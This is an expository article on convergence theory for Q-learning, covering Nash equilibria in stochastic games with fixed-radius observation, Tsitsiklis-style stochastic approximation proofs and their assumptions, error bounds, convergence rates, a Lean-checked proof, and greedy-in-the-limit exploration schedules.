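# Convergence to Nash equilibrium for Q-learning agents that see only a fixed radius

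## Stochastic games, independent learners and limited sight

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards how to act in a shared environment. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, an agent keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation and corrects one entry after every step. A single agent in an unchanging environment ends up with the right scores, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. When several agents learn together, it is less clear what the right scores are, because the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual answer, from game theory, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

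Much of the theory assumes that every agent sees everything, but real agents often have sensors with a limited range. *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies Q-learners that always see the agents within a fixed radius and never those beyond it. It proves, under several assumptions, that the learners' Q-values end close to those a Nash equilibrium would produce. What this implies about the agents' behaviour depends on which game the equilibrium belongs to and how the agents choose actions from their Q-values.

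### The game and its equilibria

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, which are played over many steps. Each game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At each step, the reward function Rᵢ(s, a) gives agent i's reward when the state is s and the agents' joint action is a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much an agent cares about later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now.

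In an example game, twenty agents move on a ten-by-ten grid with a few heavy crates on it. At each step an agent stays put, moves one cell in any of four directions, or lifts. Two agents that try to enter the same cell collide, lose 1 each and stay where they were. If two agents beside the same crate lift in the same step, they earn 1 each and a new crate appears somewhere at random. The state is the position of every agent and crate. An agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own.

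A policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if those probabilities depend on the current state only. Write Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for agent i's expected discounted reward from state s when it follows πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The policies form a stationary Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy σᵢ,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; σᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

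In an ε-Nash equilibrium, the inequality holds once ε is subtracted from the right-hand side, so no agent gains more than ε by deviating. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, trace the existence result to Shapley for two players with opposed rewards, and to Fink and Takahashi for any finite number of agents with any rewards. The result also requires finitely many states and actions.

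Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a Nash equilibrium may exist without being unique. If two agents stand midway between a northern and a southern crate, "both go north" and "both go south" can each be an equilibrium. A Nash Q-value is the expected discounted reward from a joint action when all agents follow a given Nash equilibrium afterwards, so Nash Q-values can differ between equilibria.

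### What a radius hides

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives an observation instead of the full state. On the grid with a fixed radius r, agent i's observation oᵢ contains its own position and the agents and crates at most r steps away. Subramanian and colleagues also study a setting where the probability that an agent sees another falls with distance, but their convergence proof covers only the fixed radius.

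An agent with a radius of 2 already sees every agent it could collide with or lift with on the next step, because two agents that can do either are at most two steps apart. It lacks information that matters for later steps, such as whether an agent three cells away is about to arrive, or whether a more distant region is empty and no partner will come from it.

### Q-learning, alone and in company

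A Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A lone Q-learner estimates the Q-values of the best policy. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. If the old entry is 0.50, the reward is 0, the best entry in the next state is 1.00, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the bracket equals 0.90 and the entry moves a tenth of the way toward it, to 0.54. The learner needs no model of the environment, because each observed transition is a sample of how the environment behaves. Watkins and Dayan proved that with finitely many states and actions the table converges, with probability 1, to the optimal Q-values, if the agent explores enough and the learning rates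 shrink suitably. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that no such global guarantee holds outside the tabular setting. Most large experiments fall outside it because they replace the table with a neural network.

This update can be applied to a game in two obvious ways. A joint-action learner observes everyone's actions and keeps an entry Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for every joint action. For twenty agents with six actions each, that is 6²⁰ entries per state, about 3.7 million billion. An independent learner runs the single-agent update on only its own observations, actions and rewards, as if nobody else were learning. In the same example, it keeps six entries per observation. In the version with the least information that Ozdaglar and colleagues consider, a player may not even know that it has an opponent. The fixed-radius learners of Subramanian and colleagues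 fall between joint-action and independent learners, since each one uses the actions of the neighbours it can see to estimate the average action around it.

Other learners make the environment change, which undermines the single-agent proof. Suppose an agent and its partner stand on opposite sides of a crate, and lifting earns the agent a reward of 1 if the partner lifts too and 0 otherwise. While the partner lifts nine times in ten, lifting is worth 0.9 on average. If the partner later learns of a better option and lifts only four times in ten, the same action in the same state is worth 0.4. The physics of the grid has not changed, but the agent's expected reward and the probabilities of its next state have, because both average over the partner's actions. Estimates built from old samples are therefore out of date. Observing joint actions solves part of the problem, since the expected reward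 and next-state probabilities are fixed once everyone's action is known, but future value still depends on policies that are changing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that independent learners may fail to converge outside some special settings, though they often perform acceptably in practice.

### Three equilibria a learner might reach

The full-sight equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the fully observed game. Its policies are functions of the state, and the Nash Q-values in the theorem of Subramanian and colleagues come from it.

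Agents with a radius usually cannot represent such a policy. Suppose an agent with a radius of 2 stands beside a crate and sees no other agents. In one state a partner is three cells away and approaching, and the equilibrium policy is to wait. In another the nearest agent is across the grid, and the equilibrium policy is to leave. The two states look identical to the agent, so a policy that reads only the current observation must give the same action probabilities in both and is wrong in at least one. This problem does not arise in games whose equilibrium prescribes the same action in all states that look alike. Memory helps if earlier observations distinguish the two states, but here they may not. To compare their Q-values with the Nash Q-values, Subramanian and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that every agent has access to the full global state.

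A more natural aim for agents with limited sight is a local-sight equilibrium, in which every agent's policy uses only its own observations and no agent gains by switching to another policy of that kind. Whether one exists can depend on how much memory the policies have, as a game in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) shows. Each player occupies one of ten numbered positions, sees only its own, and receives a penalty that grows with the error in its guess of how all the players are distributed. At each step a player usually jumps to the average position, rounded up, and occasionally to position 10. A player whose last three positions were 10, 5 and 10 can tell from the move to 5 that the average was then above 4 and at most 5. A player that uses only its current position, 10, does not have that information. Good guesses therefore require memory,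 so the game has no exact equilibrium in memoryless policies that holds from every starting distribution.

Even the existence of a Nash equilibrium is hard to prove when a finite number of players can use memory, according to *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017). The usual workaround is to solve the game for an infinite population and use the solution as an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the finite game. Learning such an equilibrium is harder still. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that independent learners reach an approximate equilibrium, but their algorithm estimates a model and improves policies gradually instead of using Q-learning. Their proof requires that each agent's state changes only through its own actions and that its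 observations depend only on its own state. A single function must also track every agent's gain from changing its own policy, and the initial belief about the hidden state must matter less as observations accumulate. The grid violates the condition on states because a collision stops both agents, and an agent that sees its neighbours violates the condition on observations.

The remaining candidate, subjective equilibrium, is a much weaker condition. Yongacoglu and colleagues interpret an independent learner as believing that its observations are the full state of a one-agent problem. They show that each agent's Q-values converge under any observation rule if all agents hold their policies fixed while exploring every action and the underlying states keep recurring. Each agent then compares the value of its current policy with the best entry in its learned table. The policies form a subjective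 equilibrium when no agent finds a shortfall greater than ε at any observation.

The values that the agents learn need not be the true values of anything in the game. For example, suppose the agent beside the crate sees nobody, but a partner is on its way a fifth of the time. If waiting is worth 0.9 when a partner is coming and nothing otherwise, the learner's entry for waiting settles near 0.18, an average over situations it cannot tell apart. The weights in that average depend on everyone's current policy, including the agent's own, so the entry would be different if the agent moved differently. An agent whose policy is near-optimal according to its own table may therefore still be more than ε short of its best reply. Yongacoglu and colleagues defend subjective equilibrium as a prediction of where such learners stop, and explicitly not as an approximation to Nash equilibrium. They say it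 is an open problem whether a subjective equilibrium always exists when agents see only their own state.

### Close values and close play

Ozdaglar and colleagues say that a learning process has reached an equilibrium only when both its Q-values and its play converge, meaning that the numbers in the Q-table and the policies each approach a limit. Either can converge without the other.

Suppose an agent's true values are 1.00 for waiting at a crate and 0.95 for walking off to another job. Its estimates are each wrong by 0.03, in opposite directions, so they are 0.97 and 0.98. The greedy action, the one with the highest estimate, is then to walk off. An error of size e in each estimate can flip the choice whenever the gap between the true values is smaller than 2e. Here the gap is 0.05 and 2e is 0.06.

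For a single agent this matters little. Each greedy choice loses at most 2e, so the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), which is 0.6 for γ = 0.9 and usually far less in practice. In a game, one agent's error can also harm others. Suppose a second agent is heading to that crate because the first was going to wait. The first agent loses 0.05 by leaving, but the second finds no partner and gets nothing. The second would gain 0.95 by deviating to a job like the one the first agent took, which is more than thirty times the error in the first agent's table. A bound on the distance between Q-values therefore gives no comparable bound on how far the resulting policies are from equilibrium, unless the gaps between action values are known to be wide.

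Agents with exact Q-values can also fail to play an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose whether to enter a free cell. An agent gets 1 for entering alone, −1 if both enter, and 0 for holding back. If each enters with probability one half, entering and holding back are both worth 0, so neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and this is an equilibrium. But because the values are tied, a greedy agent has no reason to enter with probability one half, and if both agents break the tie by entering, they collide every time. An agent with inaccurate values can also play correctly. If it estimates two actions at 1.40 and 0.50 when their true values are 1.00 and 0.95, it still chooses the better one.

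Subramanian and colleagues set out to bound the difference between two Q-values. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023), which builds on the fixed-radius method, instead reports their 2021 result as showing that the fixed-radius setting is close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Five assumptions

Proofs that Q-values converge, for one learner or many, draw on a common stock of assumptions in varying combinations. Five of them matter most once agents have limited sight:

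- Infinite exploration: the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Greedy limiting policies: over time, each agent's policy tends toward the action with the highest score in its table.
- Bounded rewards: no reward is larger in size than some fixed number.
- Monotone and continuous update maps: the rule that turns the current table into new target values never lowers a target when an entry rises, and a small change in the table makes only a small change in the targets.
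- Vanishing information delay: updates may use out-of-date values, but the agents eventually discard any given old value, however long that takes.

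## Why one learner's Q-values converge, and what each assumption does

Most convergence proofs for several Q-learners adapt a proof for one learner in an unchanging environment. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives a single-learner proof that allows updates to use outdated information, and the fixed-radius proof uses modified versions of its assumptions. The 1994 paper treats Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that take small steps toward a noisy evaluation of a map.

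### Q-learning as a noisy search for a fixed point

List the entries of the Q-table as one long vector x, with one component i for each state-action pair (s, a). The Bellman map F turns one table into another:

Fᵢ(x) = E[r | s, a] + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ x(s′, a′).

Each entry of F(x) is the expected reward plus γ times the largest entry of x for the next state, averaged over the possible next states. When γ is below 1, F has exactly one fixed point, a table x* with F(x*) = x*, and its entries are the optimal Q-values.

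An agent that knew the rewards and transition probabilities could simply apply F over and over. A Q-learner sees one reward and one next state at a time, so the bracket in its update equals Fᵢ plus a random error wᵢ(t). The update becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + αᵢ(t) ( Fᵢ(xⁱ(t)) − xᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t) ).

In the earlier example, the old entry was 0.50, the bracket was 0.90 and α was 0.1. If the bracket averages only 0.70 over all possible next states, then Fᵢ is 0.70 and the noise is 0.20. The entry moves to 0.54 instead of the 0.52 that a noiseless update would give.

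The learning rate αᵢ(t), which this theory calls a step size, is 0 for every entry i that the learner does not update at time t. The vector xⁱ(t) is the copy of the table used to update entry i, and its component j is the value of entry j at some time τⁱⱼ(t) ≤ t. Ordinary Q-learning uses the current table, so every τⁱⱼ(t) equals t. The theory allows older values to cover parallel machines, in which processors update different entries and may not have one another's latest results.

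The standard theory of the time did not cover this iteration because its usual proofs tracked a smooth measure of error, such as the Euclidean distance, which the Bellman map can increase. Suppose the only error is that the best entry in one state is too high by 1, and ten other state-action pairs always lead to that state. With γ = 0.9, one application of F makes those ten entries wrong by 0.9. The Euclidean distance rises from 1 to about 2.8, while the largest single error falls from 1 to 0.9. Proofs for Q-learning therefore measure error in the maximum norm ‖x‖, the largest absolute component of x.

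### The assumptions

Tsitsiklis makes one assumption each about delays, noise and step sizes, and offers a choice of two about the map.

- Delays: every τⁱⱼ(t) tends to infinity with probability 1, so the learner eventually discards any given old value.
- Noise: given the whole history up to the choice of step sizes, wᵢ(t) has mean zero. Its variance is at most A + B M(t)², where A and B are constants and M(t) is the largest absolute value that any entry has had so far.
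- Step sizes: each αᵢ(t) lies between 0 and 1, and for every i the sum of αᵢ(t) over time is infinite while the sum of αᵢ(t)² stays below a constant.
- Map, monotone version: F is monotone and continuous, has a unique fixed point x*, and satisfies F(x) − re ≤ F(x − re) ≤ F(x + re) ≤ F(x) + re for every r > 0, where e is the vector of ones.
- Map, contraction version: ‖F(x) − x*‖ ≤ β‖x − x*‖ for some β below 1. The norm may weight the components differently.

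With the contraction version, x(t) converges to x* with probability 1. With the monotone version it does so if x(t) also stays bounded.

Q-learning meets the noise condition if the rewards have finite variance, because the error from sampling the next state is bounded by the range of values in the table. The step-size condition requires infinite exploration. Since αᵢ(t) is 0 whenever the agent does not try pair i, the step sizes for that pair can sum to infinity only if the agent tries it infinitely often. The agent's policy does not have to become greedy. The update takes the maximum over next actions whatever the agent does next, so the table can converge even if the agent acts at random forever.

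The shift condition, given by the inequalities with re, means that raising every entry by r raises no output by more than r. Together with monotonicity, it already implies continuity. Let r be the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries of tables x and y. Then y ≤ x + re, so F(y) ≤ F(x + re) ≤ F(x) + re, and the same argument works with x and y swapped. Therefore, no output changes by more than the largest change in the input.

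### The squeeze proof for monotone maps

The monotone proof encloses the table between an upper and a lower bound and shows that both bounds close in on x*. Boundedness supplies the starting bounds, since some r makes x* − re ≤ x(t) ≤ x* + re true at all times. Call these bounds L⁰ and U⁰. Then define

Uᵏ⁺¹ = ½ (Uᵏ + F(Uᵏ)) and Lᵏ⁺¹ = ½ (Lᵏ + F(Lᵏ)).

These sequences are deterministic. By the shift condition, F(U⁰) ≤ F(x*) + re = U⁰, so the upper bound does not rise at the first step. Since F is monotone, induction gives F(Uᵏ) ≤ Uᵏ⁺¹ ≤ Uᵏ for every k. Monotonicity also keeps the bound at or above x*, because Uᵏ ≥ x* implies F(Uᵏ) ≥ F(x*) = x*. The upper bounds therefore converge. Their limit is a fixed point because F is continuous, and it is x* because the fixed point is unique. The lower bounds rise to x* in the same way.

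For a single entry with mean reward 1 and γ = 0.5, F(x) = 1 + 0.5x and x* = 2. With r = 4, the upper bounds begin 6, 5, 4.25 and the lower bounds begin −2, −1, −0.25. Each bound's distance to 2 shrinks by a quarter at each step.

We still need to show that, for every k, the random table eventually stays between Lᵏ and Uᵏ. Suppose it does so for some k from time tₖ on. The delay assumption ensures that, after some later time, every update reads only values from tₖ or later, so every copy xⁱ(t) also lies between the bounds. Because F is monotone, Fᵢ(xⁱ(t)) ≤ Fᵢ(Uᵏ).

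From that time on, xᵢ(t) is at most Xᵢ(t) + Wᵢ(t). Here Xᵢ starts at Uᵏᵢ and moves toward Fᵢ(Uᵏ) with the learner's step sizes but no noise, and Wᵢ starts at 0 and averages only the noise. Wᵢ(t) tends to 0 because the noise has zero mean and bounded variance and the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The weight of the starting value in Xᵢ(t) is the product of all the factors 1 − αᵢ, which also tends to 0 because the step sizes have an infinite sum.

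Wait until that weight is at most ¼ and the noise is at most a quarter of the smallest positive gap between Uᵏ and F(Uᵏ). For every component with a positive gap,

xᵢ(t) ≤ ¼ Uᵏᵢ + ¾ Fᵢ(Uᵏ) + ¼ (Uᵏᵢ − Fᵢ(Uᵏ)) = ½ (Uᵏᵢ + Fᵢ(Uᵏ)) = Uᵏ⁺¹ᵢ.

Components with no gap already satisfy the new bound, because for them Uᵏ⁺¹ᵢ = Uᵏᵢ. In the example, the first round has U = 6 and F(U) = 4, so X falls to 4.5 or less. The noise adds at most 0.5, so the entry is at most 5 from then on. Repeating the argument for every k, with both the upper and lower bounds, shows that x(t) converges to x*. The proof doesn't show how fast, because the waiting times depend on the run and the proof gives no limit on them.

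### Contraction is enough when γ is below 1

The Bellman map F is a contraction whenever γ < 1. If two Q-tables differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima differ by at most d in every state. Discounting multiplies this bound by γ, so ‖F(Q) − F(Q′)‖ ≤ γ‖Q − Q′‖.

Tsitsiklis uses this to shrink a single error bound. Suppose that from some time on every entry is within Dₖ of x*. Once the learner stops using values from before that time, every noiseless target is within βDₖ of x*. Each entry is a weighted average of its starting value, these targets and the noise, and the weight of the starting value and the total effect of the noise both tend to 0. So the error eventually stays below Dₖ₊₁ = β(1 + 2ε)Dₖ, for any small ε > 0 with β(1 + 2ε) < 1. With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, each round reduces the bound by 1%. The argument can be repeated indefinitely, so the error tends to 0.

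The contraction argument uses the same assumptions about delays, noise and step sizes, but it doesn't need monotonicity or separate assumptions of continuity and boundedness. For example, F(x) = −0.9x is a contraction although it reverses order. Monotonicity therefore doesn't need to be assumed for a single learner with γ < 1, but it can help prove that the Bellman map is a contraction. Adding r to every entry of a Q-table raises every Bellman output by exactly γr, so with monotonicity the earlier continuity argument gives ‖F(Q) − F(Q′)‖ ≤ γ‖Q − Q′‖.

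The monotone proof is useful when γ = 1. For example, an agent looking for the least-cost route to a destination on a road map may follow a policy that drives around a loop forever, and the Bellman map need not be a contraction in any norm. Convergence then requires that such loops have positive expected cost and that the Q-table stays bounded. The table stays bounded if the costs and its starting values are non-negative.

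The contraction proof also works for some valuation rules other than the maximum over next actions. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several Q-tables, takes the smallest estimate of each action across them, and values the next state at the largest of these minima. The paper proves convergence for any rule that returns the ordinary maximum when all the tables agree and whose output never changes by more than the largest change in a table entry.

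### How learning fails without each assumption

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, with γ = 0. Action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, 1.5 on average. The first try of each action sets its Q-value to the reward received. If B gives 0 on its first try, a greedy agent chooses A forever, and B's Q-value stays at 0. Q-values also stop updating in any part of the environment that the agent cannot return to. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) shows that if a learner starts in a set of states it can never leave, its error never falls below the largest initial error outside that set.

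Step sizes that shrink too fast also leave part of the initial value in the Q-table entry, even if the agent keeps trying that state-action pair. With steps 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product of the factors 1 − α tends to ½, so half of the initial value remains after infinitely many updates.

A constant step size α has the opposite problem, because the entry never stops reacting to noise. For a simple linear example, *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) bounds the mean squared error by ασ²/(2 − α) plus a term that decays exponentially, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.1, the estimate of its mean eventually fluctuates with a typical error of about 0.11. A smaller α reduces the fluctuation but slows learning.

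Without the delay assumption, updates could keep using old values and prevent convergence, even if the noise and step sizes meet their assumptions. Suppose an action earns 0 and always leads to a state worth 10, so with γ = 0.9 the action is worth 9. If all entries start at 0 and every update of this action uses the next state's value from time 0, the target is always 0 and the entry stays at 0, however often the agent tries the action.

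A delay of 10 steps does not prevent convergence, because the update at step t reads the value from step t − 10, and t − 10 tends to infinity. Even a delay of t/2 is harmless, because t/2 also tends to infinity. If the next state's value stays within 0.1 of 10 from step 5,000 on, every reading from step 10,000 on is within 0.1 of 10. Long delays do slow convergence, though. When values must pass through a chain of ten states, and each state's update reads the next state's value with a delay of t/2, each link can double the wait, for a factor of up to 1,024.

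The noise assumption rules out a learner that sees a result before deciding whether to update on it. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learner skips every update that would use a 0, its Q-value converges to 1 instead of 0.5. Tsitsiklis does let the learner choose its next state-action pair based on everything it has seen. Watkins and Dayan's earlier proof implicitly excluded such choices, which an agent makes whenever it explores according to its own estimates.

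Dropping different conditions on the map causes different failures. With γ = 1, an action that earns 0 and returns to the same state gives F(x) = x for that entry, so every number is a fixed point. If its reward is instead noisy with mean zero, the entry converges to a random number. Without monotonicity or contraction, entries can drive each other apart. Take F₁(x) = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ and F₂(x) = 2x₂ − 1.5x₁. This map is continuous, satisfies the shift condition and has 0 as its only fixed point, but the targets for the table (1, −1) are (3.5, −3.5), and further updates push the entries away from 0 without limit.

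### What bounded rewards add

Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds R in size and the table starts at 0, every entry stays within R/(1 − γ) of 0. This is because each update averages an old entry of size at most R/(1 − γ) with a target of size at most R + γR/(1 − γ), which equals R/(1 − γ). *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Qu and Wierman, 2020) uses this bound to show that the noise in any update is at most 2R/(1 − γ) in size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every entry stays between −10 and 10, and no noise term exceeds 20 in size. These limits hold at every step of every run, which makes it easier to calculate how long learning takes.

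Convergence alone does not require bounded rewards. Tsitsiklis requires only finite variance, so rewards can have normally distributed noise, which is unbounded. The noise variance may grow with the entries in the Q-table, so the proof must first show that the table stays bounded. It divides the noise by a scale G(t), which jumps up when the largest entry becomes too large. The scaled noise has bounded variance, and its accumulated effect eventually becomes small. From then on, contraction pulls large entries back faster than noise can push them out, so G(t) stops increasing and the table stays bounded.

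### Errors that fade and errors that stay

Proofs for several agents often use a more compact result, because it allows for errors in the targets. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, proved the original version, and Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, added the term cₜ that makes it so useful. Let Δᵢ(t) be the error in entry i at time t, and suppose

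Δᵢ(t+1) = (1 − αᵢ(t)) Δᵢ(t) + αᵢ(t) Gᵢ(t),

where Gᵢ(t) is the error in the sampled target. Then Δ(t) tends to 0 with probability 1 under four conditions:

- There are finitely many entries.
- The step sizes lie between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.
- ‖E[G(t) | past]‖ ≤ κ‖Δ(t)‖ + cₜ, where κ < 1 and cₜ tends to 0 with probability 1.
- The variance of each Gᵢ(t), given the past, is at most K(1 + ‖Δ(t)‖)² for some constant K.

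For ordinary Q-learning, Δ is the current Q-table minus the optimal one, κ is γ, and cₜ is 0. SARSA, a variant that Singh and colleagues study, updates with the value of the agent's next action instead of the maximum over actions. Exploratory actions then make the target too low on average, and cₜ measures by how much. cₜ goes to zero if the policy becomes greedy over time.

The term cₜ can converge to 0 at any rate. If cₜ eventually stays below some c, the contraction argument bounds the limiting error by c/(1 − κ). Because cₜ converges to 0, this applies to every c > 0, so the limiting error is 0.

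The same reasoning shows what happens when the error does not fade. Suppose an update should use the next state's value maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) but uses an estimate that can be wrong by up to ε at every step. The estimate could come from an agent that cannot see the whole state. Its error enters the target after discounting, so

‖E[G(t) | past]‖ ≤ γ‖Δ(t)‖ + γε.

Now cₜ equals γε forever, and the lemma no longer applies. The table still stays bounded, because a constant error does not change how the targets grow with the table. Let D be the limiting error, the smallest number such that the error eventually stays below any number greater than D. Later targets then have an expected error of at most about γD + γε, and the entries are averages of those targets plus noise that fades. So D ≤ γD + γε, which gives

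D ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound γε/(1 − γ) is 0.095/0.05 = 1.9, which is 19 times ε. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it is 9.9. If ε is the error in the whole target instead of the next state's value, the numerator is ε instead of γε, and the bound for γ = 0.95 is 2.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If there is one state with one action and a reward of r, and every update overestimates the next value by exactly ε, the entry converges to the solution of q = r + γ(q + ε), which is too high by γε/(1 − γ). Errors that vary in sign may partly cancel, so the entry may end closer to its true value. If the errors keep changing over time, the table may keep moving within the bound without converging.

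With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, all true values lie between −20 and 20, so an error of 1.9 is moderate. The earlier bound on the greedy policy's total loss, 2e/(1 − γ), is then 76. The values of any two policies differ by at most 40, so the bound guarantees nothing about the greedy policy.

### Weaker conditions and rates

*Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2023) relaxes several of these assumptions. It lets the learner update any number of entries at each step. It also allows the noise to have a non-zero mean that fades, and a variance that grows as long as the step sizes shrink fast enough. Its condition on the mean is stricter than the lemma's condition on cₜ. With step sizes of 1/t, an error that fades like 1/log t satisfies the lemma but not this condition, because the sum of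 step size times error is infinite. The paper also requires delays to have a fixed upper limit, so its theorem does not cover a delay of t/2, which the 1994 theorem does.

Karandikar and Vidyasagar also replace infinite exploration with a condition on the environment that is easier to check. For each action, an agent that repeats that action forever must be able to reach every state from every other state. They contrast this with checking every policy, which may be computationally intractable. The condition fails on the grid with crates because an agent that always moves north ends up at the northern edge and never comes back.

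A proof of convergence does not show how long learning takes, which depends heavily on the step size. Suppose one Q-table entry is updated without noise, its state always leads back to itself, and the step size is 1/t, which satisfies the standard conditions. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/t, so the error shrinks roughly like t^−(1−γ). With γ = 0.95, halving the error takes about a million times as many steps as have already passed. Step sizes proportional to 1/((1 − γ)t) remove this problem.

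Qu and Wierman prove a finite-time bound for a learner that uses one continuous run of experience, with a fixed exploring policy and bounded rewards. With suitably scaled step sizes, the number of steps needed to bring the error in every Q-value down to ε grows like 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 320 million, before multiplying by the factors for reward size and difficulty of exploration. The bound also grows with 1/μ², where μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on its least-tried state-action pair.

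*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* gives the average update, which shows how μ affects convergence. If an agent tries a pair on a share μ of its steps, each step moves that entry toward its Bellman target by only a fraction μ of a full update on average. The contraction factor per step is therefore 1 − μ(1 − γ). If the rarest pair comes up once in a thousand steps and γ = 0.95, the factor is 0.99995. Trying every pair infinitely often guarantees convergence, but convergence is extremely slow when some pairs are rarely tried.

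*Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves faster convergence rates than earlier papers for contracting maps when the samples come from one continuing run, and these rates hold with probability 1. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) studies how closely the random error of Q-learning follows a normal distribution, which matters for confidence intervals. An example with two states and one action shows that correlation between successive samples can slow the approach to a normal distribution even when there is no maximum to take. Q-learning remains inefficient when γ is close to 1, because the number of samples it needs grows faster with 1/(1 − γ) than for methods that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan with it (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

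### A computer-checked proof

Published convergence proofs of this kind have contained mistakes. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites an actor-critic paper whose erratum withdrew a main result and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore proved the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Earlier projects in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle had verified a general convergence theorem for stochastic approximation, but nobody had used it to verify Q-learning.

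The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a learner that follows one fixed policy. Under that policy, the learner must be able to reach every state-action pair from every other, and its visits must not be periodic. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these conditions, the learner's Q-values converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1.

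Zhang's proof replaces the maximum norm with a smooth substitute, the p-norm (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), instead of using the squeeze or the shrinking error bound. The p-norm approaches the maximum norm as p grows, and the Bellman update reduces it on average once p is large enough. For 100 entries and a contraction factor of 0.95, p must be at least 90. A classical theorem on random sequences that shrink on average then completes the proof. Because successive samples are correlated, the proof groups the updates into blocks. This grouping restricts ν to values above 2/3, which Zhang calls an artefact of the technique. With independent samples, the Lean proof covers every sequence of step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

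When ν is 1/2 or less, the squared step sizes sum to infinity, so the 1994 theorem does not apply. Zhang points to a 2024 method by Lauand and Meyn for these slowly shrinking steps. Constant steps are still excluded because their noise never fades.

The checked theorem assumes that the policy stays fixed while the agent learns. Zhang expects that verifying Q-learning with a changing policy will need major additions to the framework, because the sample distribution then depends on the table the learner is updating.

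## Policies that explore forever and become greedy

In practice, most learners choose actions from the table they are updating, so their policies change as they learn. They must keep trying actions that look bad, because their estimates may be wrong, and those tries usually cost reward. Singh and colleagues defined a class of policies that explore forever but lose less and less reward by doing so. They call a policy GLIE, short for greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, if it meets two conditions:

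- The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- With probability 1, the policy tends to the greedy policy for the current Q-table.

Exploration therefore has to fade, but slowly. Suppose the agent takes some action with probability pᵢ on its i-th visit to a state. If the sum of the pᵢ is infinite, the agent takes the action infinitely often with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the agent eventually stops taking it.

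### Two schedules

An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Singh and colleagues prove that this policy is GLIE if ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. Each of the m actions then has a probability of at least c/(m n(s)), and these probabilities sum to infinity over infinitely many visits to s. With ε = c/n(s)², the sum of the exploration probabilities would be finite. For c = 0.6 and six actions, the agent would explore each action in s only 0.16 times on average over an infinite run.

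Even the 1/n schedule explores very little in practice. With the same c and six actions, an agent makes an average of about 1.4 exploratory tries of each action in a million visits to a state. Reaching an average of ten tries takes about 10⁴³ visits.

A Boltzmann policy makes better-looking actions more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

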